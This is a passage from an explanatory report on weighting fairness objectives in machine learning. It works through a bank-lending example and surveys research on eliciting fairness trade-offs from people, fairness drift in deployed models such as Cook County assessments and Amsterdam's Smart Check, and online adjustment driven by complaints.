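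One remedy is to train the model on half of the data and update the multipliers on the other half, so that the model can't satisfy the constraints by memorising the data used to measure them. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) found that this made models clearly better at satisfying the constraints on new data for three of four datasets, but error rates rose because each step had less data. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) found only a marginal gain from the same remedy on the Adult dataset. It proposes a method that lets the user state how often the constraint should hold on new data, for example 90% of the time. The method came close to the stated frequency in the paper's tests, but it gives the user one more number to choose. Fixed penalties rely on the same noisy estimates,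 so these difficulties are not a reason to prefer them.

### Impossible levels and who chooses them

A weighted sum always yields some compromise, but there may be no model that satisfies a given set of constraint levels. Suppose the bank limits the group and individual penalties to 0.04 each. The group constraint requires w to be at least 0.8, and the individual constraint requires it to be at most 0.6. Between those values the model violates both constraints, so both multipliers keep growing and the prediction loss has less and less influence on training. The model drifts towards w = 0.7, where both penalties are 0.09, and training in effect ignores accuracy.

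Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful warning that the constraint levels may be impossible to meet. It is not proof, because slow training or a network that is too small can produce the same pattern, and the warning may also never appear. If the bank limits both its approval gap and its error gaps to 0.05, a solution is still possible under Matsui Smola and Smola's bound, provided that the difference between the true and false positive rates is at most a third. That difference is now 0.6, so training could satisfy both constraints by making the decisions much less informative. If the bank adds an accuracy constraint to prevent this, it may be impossible to meet all three levels together.

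Looser levels make this less likely, as Bell and colleagues' search for near-fair selections suggested. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) uses results of this kind to argue that impossibility theorems often overstate the trade-offs in practice. But someone has to decide how loose is acceptable, and the theorems don't help with that. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* ties the appropriate strength of a fairness penalty to ethical standards or regulation, and *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* warns that poorly chosen tolerances could create new disparities. The latter uses tolerances from 0.0001 to 0.05, several of them for average raw outputs. A constraint level is easy to debate when it refers to approval rates, but few people outside the development team could say whether a gap of 0.01 in raw outputs is large.

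Choosing a constraint level also involves the same judgment as choosing a weight. When the losses are convex, as in the one-parameter example, each constraint level corresponds to a weight that gives the same model. A level of 0.36 on the group penalty corresponds to λ = 2/3, and a level of 0.01 to λ = 9. A bank that picks 0.01 because it seems strict enough gets w = 0.9 and a prediction loss of 0.81, and each further small cut in the group penalty would raise the prediction loss by nine times as much. If the bank relaxes the level because of that increase, it is weighing fairness against accuracy, as it would when choosing a weight.

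## Can the weights be learned by asking people?

The bank could ask applicants, loan officers or regulators to make the judgment behind a weight or a constraint level. It could ask them for the weights in advance, as Rahman and colleagues' framework does, but few people could answer well. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 mean little to someone who doesn't know the units of each penalty, and the bank got w = 0.38 from those weights in one set of units and w = 0.98 in another. The bank can avoid this problem by showing people models instead of asking for weights. It can ask many times which of two models they prefer, then work out which weights would explain the answers. Or it can compute the frontier first and let people pick a model from it.

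### Twelve questions for a loan officer

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, developed a method for learning a whole group-fairness objective from comparisons. They assume that the person answering has a cost in mind but can't write it down:

(1 − λ) × (weighted error rates) + λ × (weighted gaps in error rates between groups).

The bank doesn't know how bad the person considers each kind of error or each gap to be, or the trade-off λ between the two parts. Each question describes two models by their error rates in each group, and the person says which model is better.

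In the one-parameter example, suppose a loan officer cares only about accuracy and group fairness, with a λ of 0.3 that the bank doesn't know. The officer wants to minimise 0.7w² + 0.3(w − 1)², which equals (w − 0.3)² + 0.21, so of any two models the officer prefers the one with w closer to 0.3. For any λ the best model has w = λ, so the bank can learn λ by finding the officer's favourite model.

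In each round, the bank takes five evenly spaced models and asks the officer four questions, each comparing two neighbouring models. It then keeps the half of the range that must contain the officer's favourite.

| Round | Models compared (values of w) | Best of the five | Range kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
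| 3 | 0.125, 0.1875, 0.25, 0.3125, 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.25 to 0.375 |

After 12 answers, the bank knows that λ is between 0.25 and 0.375, and after 40 it would know λ to within about 0.001. The units of the penalties no longer matter, because they don't affect which model the officer prefers.

The questions get harder as the search goes on. In the first round, the costs of w = 0.25 and w = 0.5 differ by 0.0375, but in the third, the costs of w = 0.25 and w = 0.3125 differ by only 0.0023. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for wrong answers when two costs are nearly equal, and prove that such mistakes shift the result only slightly. Their guarantee doesn't cover mistakes on easy questions. If the officer had preferred 0.5 to 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.5 in the first round, the bank would have kept the range from 0.5 to 1 and never returned to 0.3.

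### From one weight to all of them

With more than two objectives, comparing the bank's real models isn't enough. If the officer also cares about individual fairness, the cost of each model is (w − m)² plus a constant, where m is the weighted mean of 0, 1 and 0.4. The answers reveal only m, which isn't enough to identify the weights. Hiranandani and colleagues get around this with hypothetical models whose error rates vary independently in each group. Their procedure has three steps:

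1. Both groups have the same error rates in every question. All gaps are then zero, so the answers show how the person weighs one kind of error against another.
2. One group gets the same decision for everybody, while the other group's error rates vary. The direction of each gap is now known in advance, which makes the cost linear. Two searches of this kind, combined with the result of the first step, give the weights on the gaps.
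3. One group gets random decisions and the other has error rates at least as high. A search like the loan officer's then finds λ.

A loan officer would therefore have to judge rules that no bank would use, such as lending to everyone in group B.

The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights, which is efficient in theory but still means many questions in practice. By the formula Hiranandani and colleagues give for their experiments, the full procedure takes about 550 comparisons with two groups, yes-or-no decisions and a precision of 0.001. With five groups and five possible outcomes, it takes about 68,000. Finding λ alone takes only about 40. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020), a later extension to squared gaps, includes a separate procedure for finding λ when the other weights are already known. This seems the more realistic use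 with people.

Hiranandani and colleagues tested their method on answers simulated by computer. For each combination of two to five groups and two to five outcomes, they generated 100 random cost functions, and the method recovered them closely. On four real datasets, the recovered functions ranked 100 classifiers almost exactly as the true ones did, while standard measures such as accuracy matched the true rankings less well. But the simulated answers came from the same formula that the method assumes. A real person may accept gaps of up to five percentage points and object strongly to larger ones, and no single λ describes that view. The formula also depends only on group error rates, so it can't represent a concern for individual fairness, as Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledge.

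### Learning who counts as similar

For individual fairness, somebody has to say how similar two people are before there is a penalty to weight. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) learn this from a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't give a formula.

In each round, several applicants arrive and the bank sets each one's chance of getting a loan. The regulator names every pair of applicants whose chances differ by more than the distance between the two applicants, but doesn't say by how much. Gillen and colleagues assume a *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the straight-line distance between applicants after their features are rescaled and mixed by a matrix that the bank has to learn.

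Suppose two applicants are at a distance of 0.25, and the bank wants to favour the first as much as it is allowed to. It tries a gap of 0.4 in their chances, and the regulator objects. The regulator doesn't object to 0.2 but does object to 0.3, so the bank can infer that the distance is at least 0.2 and less than 0.3. The lack of an objection is informative only because the bank went up to its estimated limit. In the full problem the applicants change every round, so Gillen and colleagues use an existing method for learning a linear function from answers of "too high" or "not too high". The method applies because the squared distance is linear in a set of unknown numbers derived from the matrix. Each round, the algorithm chooses the chances that give the highest expected reward within its current estimates of the limits.

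With k applicants per round and n features, the algorithm exceeds a limit by more than ε in at most about k²n² log(n/ε) rounds, up to a constant factor. For a fixed ε, this bound doesn't depend on how long the bank operates. Gillen and colleagues also bound the *regret*, the reward the algorithm loses compared with the best policy in hindsight that never breaks the true limits. Over T rounds, the regret is at most roughly proportional to n√T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. They set ε to about 1/T to get this bound, so the number of violations they allow grows with the logarithm of T.

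The regulator must check every pair of applicants in each round, which means 190 pairs for 20 applicants, and the proof assumes that it never misses a violation or reports a false one. The limits also apply only within a round, so two identical applicants in different rounds can get different chances.

The algorithm learns what the individual penalty means, but not how much weight it should have. Gillen and colleagues treat the limits as fixed and maximise reward within them. A regulator who thought the limits reduced accuracy or group fairness too much would have no way to tell the algorithm. Complaints can also be used differently, as an ongoing signal for adjusting weights.

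### What people answer in practice

Both methods rely on people giving coherent answers. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, surveyed 85 people about a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of two races. Their 28 questions varied the accuracy of a model trained on each race alone and the amount of data for each race. In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B. Participants rated the fairness of three combined systems from 1 to 7. One was 88% accurate for both races, one was 83% accurate for both, and one kept the original 88% and 78%.

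When the separate models were equally accurate, participants gave higher ratings to the two systems with equal accuracy. When the separate models differed by ten points, the system that kept the difference had the highest average rating. It was rated significantly higher than the system with average accuracy for both races. The evidence that it was rated higher than the system with the higher accuracy, 88%, for both races is weaker, with p-values below 0.1 in three of four comparisons. If participants do prefer it to the 88% system, that is a serious problem for metric elicitation. The 88% system is at least as accurate for each race and has no gap, so no set of non-negative weights on errors and gaps would favor the system that kept the difference.

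Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that any system could reach 88% for Race B. They were also judging which system was fair, not which system a hospital should use. Their ratings depended on the likely cause of the difference in accuracy as well. When the race with the higher accuracy had 3 or 20 times as much training data, ratings of the three systems no longer differed significantly. This fits Binns's argument that views about fairness measures depend on beliefs about where a disparity came from.

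Many of the answers were too poor to use. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 didn't finish. Tong and colleagues then removed 109 of the 194 who did, because they answered repeated questions very differently, finished in under nine minutes or gave nearly the same rating throughout. Some of them may have only wanted to enter the gift-card raffle. Still, the exclusions leave mainly people for whom a search by comparison would work. Most of the 85 who remained were young and had technical training, so their answers may not reflect those of patients in general.

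In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) worked with people closer to those a credit model affects. They recruited 30 people without AI training and, in individual sessions of almost two hours, asked them to make the decisions an expert normally would. Participants chose which of 20 features of loan applicants to protect, picked or invented a fairness measure for each, and set the largest unfairness they would accept, from 0 to 100%. A researcher then explained that the measures might conflict and let participants rank their choices again.

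Participants wanted to protect many features that the law doesn't cover, and they chose different measures for different features. Their limits varied widely but were stricter than those in common use, such as the four-fifths rule or a maximum difference of 10%. Luo and colleagues compared participants with expert practice as described in the literature, not with experts doing the same tasks. Strict limits on many features at once may be impossible to meet. The final ranking shows which concern matters more to a participant, but not how much of one they would give up for the other.

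The analysis leaves out four of the 30 participants because they judged fairness by which features the model should use rather than by its decisions. Three others partly took a similar view. No weights on gaps in outcomes could represent what these people wanted.

The way researchers present a question may influence the answers too. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) focuses on individual fairness partly because even college-educated people can't work out group percentages in their heads, so their judgments of group fairness could depend on how a chart presents the numbers. Self-interest is another influence. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that people consider a system fairer when it decides in their favour, so they didn't tell participants which decision they would get, but real applicants often have a good idea of how they would fare.

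### Seeing the frontier first

In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) propose showing stakeholders the possible trade-offs before they choose one. Their framework has three parties. The decision-maker wants profit or some other benefit, the people subject to the decisions gain or lose from them, and a social planner judges how the gains differ between groups. An egalitarian planner wants the groups' average benefits to be equal, while a Rawlsian planner, named after John Rawls, wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible. Gupta and colleagues train a model once, try many decision rules on its scores, and plot the decision-maker's benefit against the planner's.

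The German Credit data shows why it helps to see the frontier first. With separate rules for men and women, the lender could satisfy the Rawlsian planner and keep about 98% of its maximum benefit, but removing all egalitarian unfairness left it with less than 75%. A lender that had promised to eliminate the gap before seeing these figures might have regretted it. Whoever draws the plot also has a lot of influence, because stakeholders who saw only the Rawlsian version would conclude that fairness barely reduces the lender's benefit.

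Gupta and colleagues also found that random decisions near the threshold often improved the egalitarian frontier, for the same geometric reason that lotteries helped in the cosine example. For each frontier, they measured what share of the area between a poor reference point and an ideal point it covered. On the Home Credit data, with one rule for both groups, randomness raised this share from 0.02 to 0.31 in training and from 0.01 to 0.30 on test data. On German Credit, it raised the share from 0.18 to 0.35 in training but only from 0.29 to 0.31 on test data. Stakeholders who choose a rule from a training frontier may therefore get worse results than that frontier showed.

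Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, apply the same idea to sequences of decisions. They train one network that takes the desired results as an input, so people can request different trade-offs after training. In one simulation, the network builds a team of 100 employees from applicants modelled on the Belgian population. In the other, it decides which credit card payments need an extra check. Most of the runs with several objectives combined performance with one measure of group fairness and one of individual fairness.

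In the hiring simulation, the network achieved high group fairness with only a small loss in performance, and the main conflict was between performance and individual fairness. Policies that did well on one of the two individual fairness measures did poorly on the other. In the fraud simulation, the trade-offs varied more, and changing the distance measure substantially changed one of the individual fairness scores.

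As Cimpean and colleagues print it, that score is, apart from a constant, the average similarity between people minus the average difference in their treatment. A policy can't change how similar the applicants are, so the score is highest when everyone gets the same chance, however different they are. This could explain some of the conflict with performance in the hiring simulation, since a company that hires well must treat good and bad applicants differently. Someone who picked a policy from this frontier for its individual fairness would be choosing uniform treatment instead.

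The network also learned so many trade-offs that Cimpean and colleagues had to select a representative set to display. Neither they nor Gupta and colleagues asked real stakeholders to choose from a frontier, so it is still unclear whether people choose more consistently this way than by comparing models in pairs.

### Averaging people who disagree

All these methods leave open what to do when people disagree. Suppose five people answer the bank's questions, and their values of λ are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. If the bank averages them, it will use w = 0.42, which is far from everyone's favourite. The three people with λ = 0.1 would prefer any model with a lower w, and the other two would prefer any model with a higher one.

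The average also depends on how the bank writes the weights. For example, one person might choose convex weights of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.5 on group fairness, and another might choose 0.1 and 0.9. These average to 0.3 and 0.7, so w = 0.7. If the weight on accuracy is instead fixed at 1, the same two people have penalty weights of 1 and 9, which average to 5 and give w = 0.83.

If the frontier has a dent, averaging people's weights may not produce a compromise. In the cosine example, someone with weights of 0.8 on the cost and 0.2 on the gap chooses the end with the lowest cost, and someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 chooses the end with no gap. The average weights, 0.55 and 0.45, give the first person's choice.

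One advantage of averaging is that if everyone prefers one model to another, the average weight also ranks it higher, because each person ranks models by a weighted sum of the same losses. The bank could also use the median. In the example with five people, the median is w = 0.1, and the model trained with that weight would beat any other in a majority vote. But the median would still be 0.1 if the two people in the minority had chosen 0.2 instead of 0.9. If those two were the only members of group B, many people would consider the average fairer.

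With three objectives, majority preferences may be inconsistent. Suppose the bank has three models, and three people each care about only one of the losses.

| Model | Prediction loss | Group penalty | Individual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the three people prefer Q to P, two prefer R to Q, and two prefer P to R. No set of weights can reproduce these majority preferences, and the result of a search would depend on which question came first. Hiranandani and colleagues say that a group of experts or a whole population of users could answer the questions in metric elicitation, but their proof assumes a single consistent cost, which a group may not have even if each of its members does. Gupta and colleagues leave the final choice to discussion among the stakeholders, which avoids a mechanical average but gives no rule for ending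 a disagreement.

### Affected people, the law or experts?

Luo and colleagues argue that people whom a system affects should take part on an equal footing with AI experts. These people know how a refusal affects them, and experts who pass on their views may distort them. Experts also don't have a strong record of choosing measures. According to the literature that Luo and colleagues review, experts sometimes reuse their organisation's standard measures, nearly half of studies on reducing unfairness rely on a single measure, and experts report difficulty in choosing one. The bank can use technical knowledge to predict what a given weight will do, but not to decide how much a wrongful refusal matters.

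The case for legal standards is that some protections shouldn't depend on a survey. A majority of applicants might accept a large gap that harms a small group, and using the median, as in the example above, would allow that gap. Legal standards also apply equally to every bank, and people can challenge them in court. But they cover few features and often only one measure, while Luo and colleagues' participants cared about many more. The law can also rule out models that people would prefer. Gupta and colleagues got their best trade-offs from separate rules for each group, but warn that these rules raise legal and ethical concerns about differential treatment.

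The law is better suited to setting limits that no vote can override than to choosing a model within them. The affected people have the stronger claim to make that choice, and experts can help by showing what each option would do. But if experts alone decide which benefits to count and which measures to plot, they will already have made much of the choice. The gap between 98% and 75% on the German Credit data came entirely from the choice of fairness measure, so affected people need a say before anyone computes the frontier.

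## What happens to fixed weights when data or norms change?

Suppose the bank's applicants, staff and regulator have agreed on weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the bank writes them into its training program. The agreement can go out of date in three ways. The applicant pool may change, for example if a recession hits one group harder, which moves the frontier. The bank's own loans may change the applicants, since repaying a loan builds a credit record and defaulting damages it. Or people may change their minds about how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth.

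The bank can detect a change in its applicants from its own records, but only late and in part, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The effects of its own loans appear in the same records and look much like other changes. To separate them, the bank has to compare its applicants with people or places that its decisions didn't affect. If people change their minds about what is fair, loan data won't show it, so the bank has to ask them again.

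### The same weights on a new frontier

In the one-parameter example, accuracy was best at w = 0. Suppose the applicants change so that accuracy is now best at w = 0.5, while the two penalties stay as they were. With the same weights, the best model is

w = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.63.

| | w | Prediction loss | Group penalty | Individual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.38 | 0.144 | 0.384 | 0.0004 |
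| After it, old model kept | 0.38 | 0.014 | 0.384 | 0.0004 |
| After it, retrained with the same weights | 0.63 | 0.017 | 0.137 | 0.053 |

Retraining with the same weights cuts the group penalty by almost two thirds and multiplies the individual penalty by more than a hundred. Keeping the old model means using one that is no longer Pareto-optimal, because w = 0.4 is now better on all three losses.

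The compromise w = 0.63 is right if people accepted the weights for the exchange rates they set between the losses, because group fairness now requires giving up less accuracy and the bank should get more of it. But if people accepted the weights because they liked the resulting model, which had almost no individual unfairness, the same weights no longer give them what they wanted.

Fixed constraint levels go out of date differently from fixed weights. The bank that minimised prediction loss alone, with the group penalty limited to 0.36, had a multiplier of 2/3. After the change, its most accurate model, w = 0.5, has a group penalty of 0.25 and already meets the limit, so the multiplier falls to zero. If the bank had instead fixed the penalty weight at 2/3, it would now get w = 0.7, with a prediction loss of 0.04 and a group penalty well below the level it required. The drawback of the limit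 is that a bank that checks only whether it is met would miss the chance to lower the group penalty near w = 0.5 with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Drift in an unchanged model

A model's fairness can change without retraining. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies shifts in which the share of people with a positive outcome changes within groups, but the mix of features among people with the same group and outcome does not. It proves that under such shifts, some fairness measures stay fixed for an unchanged model while others can change.

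Suppose the share of group B that would repay rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The bank's equal-errors rule still turns away 20% of would-be repayers and approves 20% of would-be defaulters in both groups, so equalised odds continues to hold. But a bank that monitored only error rates would miss that B's approval rate had risen from 0.32 to 0.38 and its PPV from 0.50 to 0.63, narrowing both gaps with group A.

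Cook County, Illinois, assesses each home's value for property tax and keeps that value in force for three years while prices change. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) measures how steeply the ratio of assessed value to sale price changes with sale price, on a logarithmic scale. A slope of zero is fair, and a negative slope means that the county over-assesses cheap homes. In the southern suburbs, the slope moved from −0.46 in 2017 to −0.38 before the county next reassessed any homes, because prices were rising fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods.

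The county then introduced a machine-learning model, one area at a time. In Chicago, in 2021, it removed about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes. In the southern suburbs, in 2023, it had no detectable effect on the slope. Rising prices had already corrected part of the problem there, and prices stalled just as the new model valued the fastest-rising neighbourhoods at the prices they had reached. Anyone who studied only one of these areas would have attributed the market's effects to the model. The staggered introduction gave Liu a comparison that most organisations lack, but with only three areas the Chicago estimate is not very firm (p = 0.03 or 0.08, depending on the specification).

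### Ten years of surgical risk models

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed risk models for much longer. They used data on 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained three models on the 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They checked each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men. They also kept a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from the actual outcomes for patients as a whole.

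Without updates, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three models. The updates had a different effect on each.

| Model | Recalibrations | Accuracy gap between women and men, with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 6 | returned to about its initial size |
| Death | 2 | grew, but less than without updates |
| Pneumonia | 4 | grew about as much as without updates |

The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. Recalibration improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close the new gap between them.

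Different measures could also move in opposite directions. In the original pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between women and men widened while the calibration gap narrowed. The calibration gap narrowed because predictions got worse for men and held steady for women, which was hardly an improvement. Recalibration then helped men more, probably because they made up 91% of the patients, and this kept the calibration gap from closing. A weighted sum of the two gaps could have stayed level through such changes, so a hospital would have needed to track each gap separately.

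Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the estimates for women have wide margins of error. Their models had no fairness penalty, and the updates only adjusted the predicted risks. The study shows that fairness drifts and that routine maintenance doesn't reliably restore it, but it didn't test how well retraining with fixed fairness weights works.

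### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government corrected its Smart Check model for fairness and then tried it on new cases. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of it and published their findings in 2025. The main sources are the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the story, and Lighthouse Reports' published methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

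The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the *false positive share*, the number of people the model wrongly flags in a group divided by everyone in that group. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong more often about Dutch applicants (40%) than non-Dutch ones (33%).

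To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. Smart Check does not directly test the method in this report, because the city weighted people's records instead of using a weighted sum of fairness regularisers. It is still relevant because the city tuned a correction on one set of applications and then applied it to another.

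| Process | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| First model, earlier applications | non-Dutch applicants and men |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally |
| Reweighted model, live pilot in 2023 | Dutch applicants and women |
| Human caseworkers | Dutch applicants and women |

In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000. It went back to its caseworkers, whose errors affected the same groups.

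Lighthouse Reports found the model's poor performance hard to explain. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the threshold was probably too low. A low threshold would explain the excess flags but not the reversal. The label may have shifted, because investigators' judgments were partly subjective and the checks in the earlier test had no consequences for applicants. Chance may also have contributed, since a 22% difference would be only about two standard errors from zero if the model wrongly flagged a fifth of 1,600 people, half of them women.

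The correction also widened the gap in how often flags were wrong and made the model less fair to full-time parents. The city didn't look for these side effects.

### Loans that change the borrowers

In Cook County, the market moved by itself. A lender also changes its own market. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a single round of this feedback. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

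75p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive if p is above 2/3. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it makes money only if p is above 0.8. A loan to someone with a 75% chance of repaying loses the bank money on average but raises the borrower's expected score by about 19 points. At 60%, the loan hurts both, and the borrower's expected loss is 15 points.

If the bank lends to a group's safest applicants first and then to riskier ones, the group's average score rises at first, peaks when p reaches 2/3, then declines and can end up below where it started. Liu and colleagues applied the model to US credit scores from 2003. Maximising profit and equalising true positive rates both raised the average score of Black borrowers. Demographic parity led the bank to lend so much more to Black borrowers that their average score fell. When a default cost the bank ten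 times what it earned on a repaid loan, it lent much less, and none of the rules lowered the average.

They also prove that if demographic parity is a penalty instead of a strict rule, raising its weight moves the bank gradually from maximum profit to full parity. In this simulation, a moderate weight helps Black borrowers but a large one harms them, and a frontier of profit against parity does not show where the harm begins. The result depends on the assumptions that a refusal has no effect and that the bank judges risk correctly. If the bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's ability to repay, fairness rules are less likely to do harm.

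*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* examines the opposite question, whether a fairness weight can be too small once the effects of lending are known. It evaluates each policy on the applicants that the policy produces. A loan at the lender's break-even point costs nothing on average today. If the borrower repays, they come back as a better customer, and if they default, the lender can refuse them next time. Lending slightly below the break-even point therefore costs almost nothing now and brings a gain later.

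In simulations with the same credit data, the fairness loss is the refusal rate of the group with more refusals. The table shows how the smallest worthwhile weight depends on the benefit of repayment when a default lowers the score by 150 points. For every weight below the figure in the second column, some higher weight improves the result for the lender or for fairness without worsening the other. The last column is calculated from the formula for the expected change in score.

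| Points gained by repaying | Smallest weight not dominated | Score needed by Black applicants at that weight | Chance of repaying above which a loan raises the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 | 80% |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 | 67% |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 | 50% |

With no weight on fairness, the required score is about 655. The more a repaid loan helps later, the larger the weight has to be. Suppose a lender chooses a weight of 0.15 when repaying adds 37.5 points to a borrower's score. If a stronger economy doubles that benefit, a higher weight would be better for both sides, even though today's applicants look the same and nobody's values have changed. The lender can't learn this from its training data, because the data doesn't include what happens to borrowers afterwards.

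The argument for larger weights depends heavily on how the lender defines the two losses. If fairness means equal refusal rates, the lender can also reduce the gap by refusing more white applicants. It did so in the simulation, where its later losses were lowest with no weight on fairness. Measuring loss by accuracy can also mislead the lender. In a test where scores could only fall, larger weights led more Black applicants to default and lowered their scores, and accuracy improved because refusing them became correct. The analysis covers only one round of lending and doesn't identify the best of the remaining weights.

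### New values or noisy answers?

When the bank asks people again, it has to decide whether a different answer means their view has changed. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) notes that researchers usually survey people about moral questions only once, which makes sense only if their answers are stable. To check this, it held ten sessions over two weeks in which the same people answered the same questions about who should receive a scarce kidney.

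*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) fits a model to each participant's decisions. The models' errors grew over time for participants whose answers and ways of deciding were both unstable. Some participants came to consider fewer factors, which could reflect a more settled view or fatigue.

Suppose the loan officer's answers implied λ = 0.3 last year and imply 0.4 now. If the implied value also varies by 0.1 from one week to the next, the bank has no good reason to retrain. The bank can check for this short-term variation by repeating some questions within a few weeks, before it interprets any change over a year.

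Changes in the law are easier to spot and can be quick. Liu notes in the Cook County study that Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required yearly impact assessments for certain algorithms, then replaced it in 2026 with one that does not require them.

### When should the bank review its weights?

Most existing rules tie reviews to the calendar or to changes in the system. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of hiring algorithms. The European Union requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. It also requires continuing data collection but doesn't specify what should trigger a review. Liu argues that audits should instead be timed to changes in the market, because fairness in the southern suburbs changed substantially while the county's values stayed frozen. For the bank, the equivalent would be a review whenever repayment rates in the two groups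 start to diverge.

Such a trigger would help with changes in the applicants but would miss changes in people's views, so asking people for their views on a regular schedule is still useful. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of flagging a gap that is only noise, and the checks are independent, the bank has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

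Rai, Tian and Xue propose managing fairness continuously in "FAIR: A Design Theory for Artificial Intelligence Fairness" (MIS Quarterly, 2026). In an interview with Livingston (2026) in *Q&A*, Tian compares fairness to cybersecurity, which no organisation can settle with a single inspection. Under their proposal, AI agents monitor the data, the model and the decision rules and flag new disparities, and people decide which disparities matter. The agents then propose and test changes, and people weigh the trade-offs and approve the changes they find appropriate. A central team sets minimum standards, and decisions with higher stakes get more human oversight.

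This division of work suits the problem, because software can measure whether a gap has widened but not whether people would still accept it. However, Tian gives no figure for how large a disparity should be before anyone acts, and monitoring alone can't show whether the bank's loans or the economy caused it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, which discusses medical AI, also raises the question of when a loss of fairness should lead to pausing a tool. Amsterdam did stop using its model, but the alternative process had its own biases, so anyone considering a pause needs to compare the model with whatever would replace it.

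The bank also has to decide which changes need approval. If only new weights need it, the retrained model with w = 0.63 would go into use without approval, even though its individual penalty is more than a hundred times the one people had agreed to. Online algorithms, which adjust the trade-off while they run, make such changes far more often.

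## Can an algorithm adjust the trade-off while it runs?

An online algorithm makes a decision, observes some of the results, and uses them to make the next decision. If such an algorithm could adjust the balance between fairness measures, the bank wouldn't have to retrain and seek approval every time its applicants or their views changed. But the algorithm needs a signal of how well the current balance works. Researchers have tried two signals, the complaints a system receives and a reward that combines income with fairness.

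### Complaints as the signal

Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Individual and Group Fairness*, argue that any unchanging definition of fairness becomes unrealistic once people use a system, because new groups find problems that its designers never measured. Their model lets complaints determine which fairness criteria the system meets. It represents the criteria as a graph, with an edge between any two that the system can't satisfy together. Each criterion is either *fixed*, meaning satisfied, or *unfixed*. Fixing one takes staff time, lowers accuracy or has some other drawback, and it unfixes every criterion that conflicts with it.

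Suppose the bank considers equal error rates, predictive parity and equal approval rates. Equal error rates conflict with each of the other two, but the equal-approvals rule satisfied those two together. The bank therefore has five possible states: no criterion satisfied, any one satisfied, or both predictive parity and equal approval rates satisfied. If it is in the last state and equalizes its error rates, it loses the other two.

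At each step the algorithm fixes one criterion or does nothing. Complaints then arrive, and staff or a classifier assign them to criteria. The loss for the step is the sum of the losses from the fix and from the complaints. Awasthi and colleagues treat this as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action moves the system to a new state and the average loss depends only on the action and the state it leads to. Each fix adds to the loss only once, so in the long run the best policy is to find the state with the lowest average complaint loss and stay there.

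| Criterion | Average loss per step if unfixed | Average loss per step if fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 5 | 1 |
| Predictive parity | 3 | 1 |
| Equal approval rates | 2 | 1 |

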